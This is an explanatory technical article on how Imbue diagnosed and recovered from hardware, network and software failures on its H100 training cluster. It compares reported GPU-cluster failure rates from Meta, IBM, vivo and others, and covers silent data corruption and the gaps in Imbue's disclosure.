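Imbue's engineers used profiling tools, which record where a program spends its time, to trace a gradual decline in MFU over a run to Python's garbage collection. Albrecht said that when they first saw the decline, they wondered whether the cluster was getting "lazy or tired". Heat building up in the switches was a plausible explanation, but they never found any evidence of it.

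Python automatically frees memory that a program no longer needs. As part of this, it occasionally pauses the program to search for groups of objects that refer only to each other. Imbue's run had a separate process for each GPU, and each paused on its own schedule. According to Albrecht, the pauses began at slightly different times but drifted further apart until their timing was practically random.

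The drift matters because every GPU waits for the slowest one. Suppose each of 4,088 processes pauses in 0.1% of steps. If they all pause in the same steps, the pauses delay 0.1% of steps. If they pause independently, at least one process pauses in about 98% of steps, so the run slows down even though no single process has become slower. Restarting the run lined the processes up again, which explains why MFU recovered.

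Imbue turned off automatic garbage collection and had all the machines collect garbage at the same set intervals, which made the sag disappear. Frankle had seen the same problem at Databricks and fixed it the same way. Leaving collection off would be simpler, but unused memory could then pile up. When machines ran out of main memory, Imbue checked, among other things, whether its code was collecting garbage often enough.

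### Crashes and hangs

Imbue considered a crash at startup the best kind of failure, since it should be easy to reproduce. One such crash came from a quirk in FSDP, the method that divides the model among the GPUs, and relaunching fixed it. Others happened when GPU or CPU memory ran out. When CPU memory runs out, Linux kills a process, and the training program may report only a lost connection. The kill is recorded in the machine's system log, outside the container, so Imbue made the health check fail when the log contained such a record, and restarted the machine.

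Training data could also crash a run partway through. One enormous document could exhaust the memory of a GPU or a machine. Imbue loaded its data in the same order every time, so a crash of this type happened again at the same step. Imbue could also test for it by replacing the data with zeros. If the crash went away, the data had caused it.

Hangs were harder to diagnose because they left so little information. If one worker (the process that runs one GPU) dies or falls behind, the others wait for it at the next exchange of data. In Imbue's example, every worker reported the same timeout at once after a ten-minute limit, so the messages came from workers that had not caused the hang. A ten-minute wait on the full cluster would waste about 680 GPU-hours.

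Imbue modified NCCL to log which exchanges were in progress, and then often had to look for missing entries. If 4,087 workers have logged the start of exchange 408,951 and the remaining worker's log stops at 408,950, that worker is the suspect. Google Cloud now recommends much the same method, counting the exchanges in each suspect machine's log, because a slow machine completes fewer. Since version 2.24, NVIDIA has included a tool in NCCL that can query the health of a running job, so other teams may no longer need their own modified version.

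After finding the stopped worker, Imbue attached debugging tools to the stuck processes to determine whether the cause was a network hang, a frozen driver or a mistake in its own Python code. One hang came from wrong threading settings, which kept some machines from starting their eight GPU processes properly.

### Finding one bad machine among 48

In the first few months, when the health checks were less thorough, Imbue often knew that training failed on a set of machines but not which machine was responsible. It used smaller runs to find the bad machine. A failing group of 48, for example, can be treated as a grid of six rows and eight columns. Imbue first launched one run on each row, six groups of eight, and then one on each column, eight groups of six, for a total of 14 runs. If the runs on row 2 and column 5 both failed, the machine where they cross was almost certainly the bad one.

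Google Cloud recommends repeatedly dividing a faulty group in half. For 48 machines this takes up to six rounds, and each round depends on the result of the previous one. Imbue's search takes two rounds, because the runs in each round can happen at the same time. If a fault takes 12 hours to appear, Imbue's search takes one day instead of up to three.

Two bad machines can make the grid's results ambiguous. If they are at row 2, column 5 and row 4, column 7, then two rows and two columns fail, and these cross at four machines. Two of the four are healthy, but the results would look identical if those two were the bad ones, so Imbue would have to test all four separately. The results are unambiguous if the bad machines share a row or column, but the chance of that for two random machines is 12 in 47, about a quarter. Imbue said that often only one run failed in each round. The method also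 assumes that a fault shows up in small runs, but a bad link high in the fabric may not.

Meta's *check-nccl* tool tests machines in pairs. One mode measures the bandwidth between every possible pair, which means 28 pairs for eight machines and 130,305 for Imbue's 511. A full pairwise test is therefore realistic only for a small group of suspect machines. A faster mode tests each machine once, with a single partner.

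### Restarting without an engineer

With three to six infrastructure engineers, Imbue could not have somebody on hand for every failure. When a run crashed, Imbue's system ran the health checks on every available machine. It classified each machine by which checks it passed, not only by the overall yes-or-no answer, and relaunched the run on the healthiest ones from the most recent checkpoint.

This only works if there are spare machines. Leaving them idle is expensive, but a run stops if any of its machines is missing. Imbue preferred to have 10 to 20% more machines than a run needed. If it did so on this cluster, its largest runs would have used about 425 to 464 of the 511 machines, or 3,400 to 3,712 GPUs. Imbue did not publish how many machines the 70-billion-parameter run used.

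Imbue handled network faults separately. UFM, the software that managed the fabric, logged every failed network component that Imbue saw, but only a handful of the log's dozens of event types mattered. Most of those were links going down or high counts of symbol errors, which are signals that arrive garbled. Imbue's scripts read the log, disabled the links and ports involved, filed repair tickets, and turned the parts back on after the repair. The released script decides which ports to disable.

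Relaunching also meant moving a lot of data. The cluster's shared connection to the outside world ran at only about 10 gigabits per second, partly because the full-speed internet connection was not ready at first, Albrecht said. Downloading a 10-gigabyte container image over this connection would take eight seconds for one machine, but 68 minutes if 511 machines each downloaded a copy. Imbue used Kraken, a free tool from Uber that lets machines pass pieces of an image to each other, as in BitTorrent. Albrecht had been skeptical of Kraken, but Imbue had almost no trouble with it.

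Imbue built a local mirror of its cloud storage for datasets and checkpoints. Albrecht called the mirror "a crappy version of S3", Amazon's storage service. It kept three copies of each file on different machines, so a file survived when one or two of those machines were out for repair. Imbue assigned files to machines with consistent hashing, which uses a fixed formula to spread them evenly. When a machine leaves, only the files on that machine have to move.

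### Ready-made versions

A team starting today would not have to write most of these checks. Meta has published its own as part of GPU Cluster Monitoring, a free set of tools that it says it uses across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Meta's *Getting Started* explains how to install the checks as a single command-line program. Its *Health Checks Documentation* lists 21 commands, which check most of the same things as Imbue's, plus others such as fan sensors and security certificates. Each check returns OK, warning, critical or unknown, so an operator can keep a machine with a minor problem in service without marking it healthy.

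Meta's tools also include *check-pci*, an open counterpart to the PCIe script that Imbue couldn't share. It compares the speed and width of a machine's PCIe connections with a list of what the machine should have. Meta's *check-ib-counters*, like Imbue's own InfiniBand check, looks for links that are up but producing errors, which can slow training without any obvious failure.

Google builds health checks into its cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU health check failures*, one check runs before each job and another in the background every two minutes. On its managed training clusters, Google Cloud also checks machines after each job. If it finds a severe fault, it stops giving the machine new work, puts the job back in the queue, then deletes and recreates the machine. It skips this recovery once a job has restarted a set number of times. Without this limit, a job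 that kept crashing because of its own bug could make the service keep replacing healthy machines.

NVIDIA now offers a similar loop for clusters that run Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel* describes a free program that detects GPU faults, takes bad machines out of service and triggers repairs. By March 2026, NVIDIA was using it on more than 40,000 GPUs. NVIDIA says the program isolates failures in minutes instead of hours.

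The slower tests still mostly run as a separate job. Google Cloud's *Manage cluster health* tells customers to run NCCL tests by hand before critical work. Google Cloud's *Test clusters* describes a scanner that can also look for slow machines and train a small model, but only on idle machines. Operators still have to decide how much training time to give up for a more thorough test.

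## How often machines failed, and what the public record shows

Imbue's only published figure for how often machines fail is a rule of thumb that about 3% break every week in clusters with the newest hardware. For Imbue's 511 machines, that would be about 15 a week, or one every 11 hours.

The host of the Latent Space podcast read out the 3% figure and concluded that Imbue would go through all its machines in a year. Albrecht replied that Imbue had heard the figure from other operators and that its own rate was "quite a bit lower". He thought this was because Imbue had traced many of its failures, perhaps more than it should have, to their root causes and then written checks for them. Neither he nor Imbue's post gave a measured rate. The 3% is therefore evidence of what H100 operators were telling each other in 2024, but is weak evidence of how often this cluster failed.

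Albrecht also objected that failures are not spread evenly, because the same few machines keep breaking until somebody fixes them properly.

### What repeat offenders change

If every machine had the same 3% chance of breaking each week, about 80% of them would break at least once in a year (1 − 0.97^52), so the host would have been roughly right. Choosing machines carefully would also be pointless, because a machine that broke last week would be no more likely than any other to break this week.

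Suppose instead that 26 machines, 5% of the cluster, cause half of the 15 weekly failures. If Imbue sets those 26 aside, the other 485 have fewer than eight failures a week, a weekly rate of 1.6%. A run on 440 of these would lose a machine about once a day, compared with once every 13 hours if failures were evenly spread. Imbue did not publish how its failures were distributed, so this split is only an illustration.

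Data from another cluster suggest that it is realistic. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 63 machines with 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs over 55 days. Xid errors identified the faulty machine in ten failures, and two machines accounted for five of them. One machine failed three times in six weeks. If the ten failures had been spread randomly across the machines, there would have been only about a 3% chance of any machine having three. The other machine failed twice on the same day, which looks more like one fault that nobody had fixed.

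Lablup also counted how often each machine was left out of the large training jobs. Three machines accounted for more than half of these absences, and none of the three had Xid failures. Operators had kept them out mainly because they seemed slow, so a list of crashes would not have included them. Imbue's "golden" set also had to exclude machines like these.

The phone maker vivo had a similar experience, cutting its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults such as memory errors, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). Vivo also found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after a repair, and it now excludes them before large runs. Imbue was slightly more optimistic, holding that a proper fix cures such machines. The report does not separate the effect of excluding machines from that of fixing faults. It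 also does not specify what the 2% is a percentage of, though it is probably machines.

The lower figure is at least consistent with another result in the report, which is that vivo trained on 2,048 GPUs for 139 hours without an interruption. If each machine had eight GPUs, a daily failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1.5 failures in that time, and a rate of 2% would mean 30. Having none would take some luck at 0.1% and be practically impossible at 2%.

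### Other clusters on the same scale

Operators report failures per day, per month or per run. These figures are easier to compare as failures per 100 machines per week, counting eight GPUs as one machine.

The best-known case is Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, on up to 16,384 H100s, or 2,048 machines. That is 419 / (2,048 × 54/7), or 2.7 per 100 machines per week. If the run sometimes used fewer machines, the true rate was higher. GPUs caused most of the interruptions. (The paper gives their share as 58.7%, but its own counts come to 268 of 419, which is 64%. The percentage beside the largest item, faulty GPUs, appears to be a mistake.)

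Meta has since improved on this. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. That is 1.6 per 100 machines per week, about 40% below Llama 3's rate. Faulty GPU arithmetic units had dropped from the top cause to fourth, which the paper credits to work on specific faults and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Albrecht gave much the same explanation for Imbue's lower rate. GPU memory was now the top cause, at 23% of interruptions, followed by PCIe devices at 18%. A firmware bug that locked drives into read-only mode contributed to the PCIe figure.

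IBM's rate looks far lower. In *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024) wrote that about 2% of machines crashed per month on average over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case. Later writers sometimes shorten this to a range. In *ReviveMoE*, for example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cited hardware failures in 2 to 5% of machines each month. The range omits that 5% was the worst case and that IBM counted only crashes.

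Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), citing Meta's training records, reports that the run was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks.

| Cluster | What the figure counts | Per 100 machines per week |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B, A100 | Interruptions of one run, from hardware, infrastructure and other outside causes | over 16 |
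| vivo, early | Hardware failures, unit not stated | 14 |
| 504 B200s | Recorded failure events (17) | 3.4 |
| Imbue's rule of thumb | Broken machines, newest hardware | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 3, H100 | Unexpected interruptions of one run | 2.7 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions of one recurring job | 1.6 |
| IBM, worst case, A100 | Machine crashes | 1.2 |
| vivo, later | Hardware failures, unit not stated | 0.7 |
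| IBM, average, A100 | Machine crashes | 0.5 |

Imbue's 3% failure rate is close to the figures for Llama 3 and the B200 cluster, so it was a sensible number to plan with. A rate "quite a bit lower" is also believable, since Meta and vivo both reduced their failure rates, but confirming it would require Imbue's own records.

### Why the rates are only roughly comparable

A job can be interrupted without a machine being broken. Of Llama 3's 419 interruptions, 54 came from software bugs. Hardware can also recover by itself, as when a network link drops briefly and comes back. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often restarting on the same hardware is enough. Restarting resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and could resolve 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to Llama 3's rate of 2.7 per 100 machines per week, between 0.7 and 2 machines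 per 100 would need a repair, reset or replacement each week.

IBM's 2% figure, by contrast, is too low because it leaves out IBM's most frequent problem, PCIe connections dropping to a lower speed. These drops could make a job run at half speed, but they weren't counted because they didn't crash the machine. Restarting the virtual machine usually fixed them.

A cluster's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Over roughly the same period, Lablup counted ten failures with Xid errors, 17 failure events, 21 failures of individual machines and 23 training runs that ended abnormally. These counts give rates from 2 to 4.6 per 100 machines per week. That range covers most of the gap between Meta's two runs and the B200 cluster, so the order of those rows in the table means little.

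Failure rates also depend on the age and type of the hardware. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because they had more memory. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models trained on a brand-new cluster, warns that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs. IBM's two-year average for A100s is therefore a poor guide to the first months of an H100 cluster like Imbue's.

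*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs and detected about 44,000 failures in that period. The failures presumably come from many jobs, because a single job with that many would have failed about every three minutes and could hardly have trained at all.

### From failures to lost time

The time lost to a failure depends mostly on how much work has to be repeated. In Lablup's study, an aborted run lost 0.98 hours of training on average, and reloading the data and checkpoint took another 33 minutes. If each failure took the same hour and a half from Imbue, a run on 440 machines at the 3% rate would lose about 20 hours a week, or 12% of its time. At a third of that rate, it would lose 4%. A rate "quite a bit lower" could therefore save a good deal of training time, but Imbue did not give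 a figure.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work repeated after a failure, but each save takes time. A standard formula, which IBM also used, gives the best interval as √(2δM), where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. On the B200 cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and runs failed every 56 hours on average, so the best interval was about 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 2.2 hours for most of the run. For a cluster with equally quick saves that failed every 11 hours, the best interval would be 20 minutes.

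On much bigger clusters, restarts can take up more time than training. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, with each restart taking up to ten minutes. That can leave only eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. On Imbue's cluster, a ten-minute restart every 11 hours would take up 1.5% of the time. Meta divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model, so that only the affected group restarts while the others continue. This raised the effective training time to 80%.

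At the rate on Meta's smaller job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a 100,000-GPU cluster would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, not every 18. Either machines in the larger cluster fail nearly three times as often, or the two figures measure different things.

### Wrong answers without an error

Albrecht's favorite failure, a GPU that computed wrong results, probably would not appear in any of these rates. Engineers call it silent data corruption, because the job keeps running while wrong numbers go into the model. Most of Imbue's health checks detect errors that the hardware reports, and its matrix test measured speed, bandwidth and memory. Imbue did not mention a test that compared a GPU's results with known correct ones, and Albrecht did not say how many GPUs failed this way.

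Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions to silent corruption. In the later 32,000-GPU job, corruption or other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the machine that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

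Meta then built a test for such machines that fixes the order of the training data and turns off the optimizations that make results vary slightly from run to run. Healthy machines should produce identical checkpoints, so a machine whose checkpoint differs may be faulty. IBM had to test idle machines as well, because NVIDIA's two quicker levels of diagnostics missed corrupted memory and the next level needs the GPU to itself.

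In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) measured how much one faulty GPU harms training. They simulated permanent defects in the H100's circuit design and recorded the wrong numbers that resulted. They then inserted errors with the same patterns into 7,664 training runs of two small language models, as if one GPU out of 16 were faulty. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76% of the runs produced a model that scored within 1% of normal. Defects that affected at most 1% of training steps did not measurably worsen this score.

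The rest mostly crashed, which engineers would notice. But some runs finished without warning and produced a worse model. In others the loss, the measure of error that engineers watch during training, looked normal while the weights drifted steadily from their correct values. Models from such runs scored lower on language tests. The larger model had only 355 million parameters, about a two-hundredth of Imbue's, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, a normal-looking loss curve is weak evidence that every GPU was calculating correctly, and Imbue did not report whether its bad GPUs were ever used in the 70-billion-parameter run.

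### What the disclosure was worth

Frankle told Latent Space, "Nobody's released this," referring to Imbue's infrastructure material. The podcast's introduction more cautiously called it the first release with this level of detail "perhaps since Meta's OPT-175B in 2022". Meta had published the records of that training run, including its interruptions. Such logbooks are rare, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* notes. Imbue's post starts at an earlier stage, with servers that could not boot, and explains causes and repairs, but it is organized by type of fault and has hardly any dates.

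Frankle's remark was out of date within weeks, because Meta's Llama 3 paper and IBM's report, both published in July 2024, included the kind of failure figures that Imbue had left out. Imbue's account is still unusual for its detail on getting a cluster to work in the first place.

The most important lesson for an outsider is that a cluster can have far more GPUs than it can use. While Imbue was repairing the InfiniBand fabric, it trained on 100 to 200 of its 511 machines, or 20 to 39% of the GPUs. Multiplying 4,088 GPUs by the number of days since delivery would have badly overestimated how much computing Imbue could do in that time.

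Spare machines reduce the usable number further, and operators disagree about how many they need. Imbue wanted 10 to 20% more machines than a run required, and IBM kept about 10% as spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training a 65-billion-parameter model, describes four spares for 60 machines, with hardware trouble almost every week. The B200 cluster had three for 60, which was too few. Its operators kept suspect machines out of the large job by running small jobs on them, which used up the spares. Automatic restarts could then fail because fewer than 60 machines were available.

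Much of Imbue's account is about network faults, but switches and cables caused only 8% of the interruptions to Llama 3's training and 5% of those in Meta's later job. The most likely reason is that Imbue was describing a new network, while Meta's was already working. Both Meta jobs ran over RoCE, the Ethernet method that Imbue considered generally less reliable than InfiniBand. Meta's figures give little support to that opinion, though they don't compare RoCE with InfiniBand.

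Staffing needs are harder to determine. Imbue's team of three to six people had a lot of help from suppliers, and five organizations ran the B200 cluster together. Starting a training job on the B200 cluster took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four machines, but with 60 machines the software made huge numbers of small, scattered reads that overwhelmed the storage system. The organizations had to work together to find the cause, comparing measurements from the software, network and storage. They then cut the start time to under eight minutes.

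### What is still missing

Imbue published no dated list of failures, no total downtime, no figures for power or cost, and no outside check of its account. At $1.89 per GPU-hour, the lowest rental rate that daily.dev quoted for Voltage Park, one idle day on 4,088 GPUs would cost about $185,000. Without a figure for total downtime, outsiders cannot tell whether Imbue's months of repairs were cheap or expensive.

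Later papers on other clusters report several of the details that Imbue did not publish. Lablup listed the date, machine and type of fault for ten failures, and how long each run had lasted. It also reported how often automatic restarts worked, which Imbue did not. Only four of 12 series of restarts got training going again, and one series failed 30 times in a row. The failures were mostly due to persistent faults, which restarting cannot fix. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic restarts worked and 3.3 hours when people had to step in.

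Imbue also described how it diagnosed failures but did not measure how well the method worked. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's tool for finding the machine behind a hang by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it picked the right server 97.8% of the time. Predicting failures has proved harder. Lablup searched 751 measurements for warning signs before its ten failures and found none that worked across the different types of fault.

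Power and cost remain much less well documented. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions that midday heat slowed training by 1 to 2% and that power use could swing by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs paused at once, but its cluster was four times the size of Imbue's. Independent checking has hardly improved either. Meta, IBM, vivo and Lablup all reported on clusters that they ran or helped to run. The B200 study comes closest to an outside view because five organizations could look at the same measurements, but all five had a stake in the cluster.
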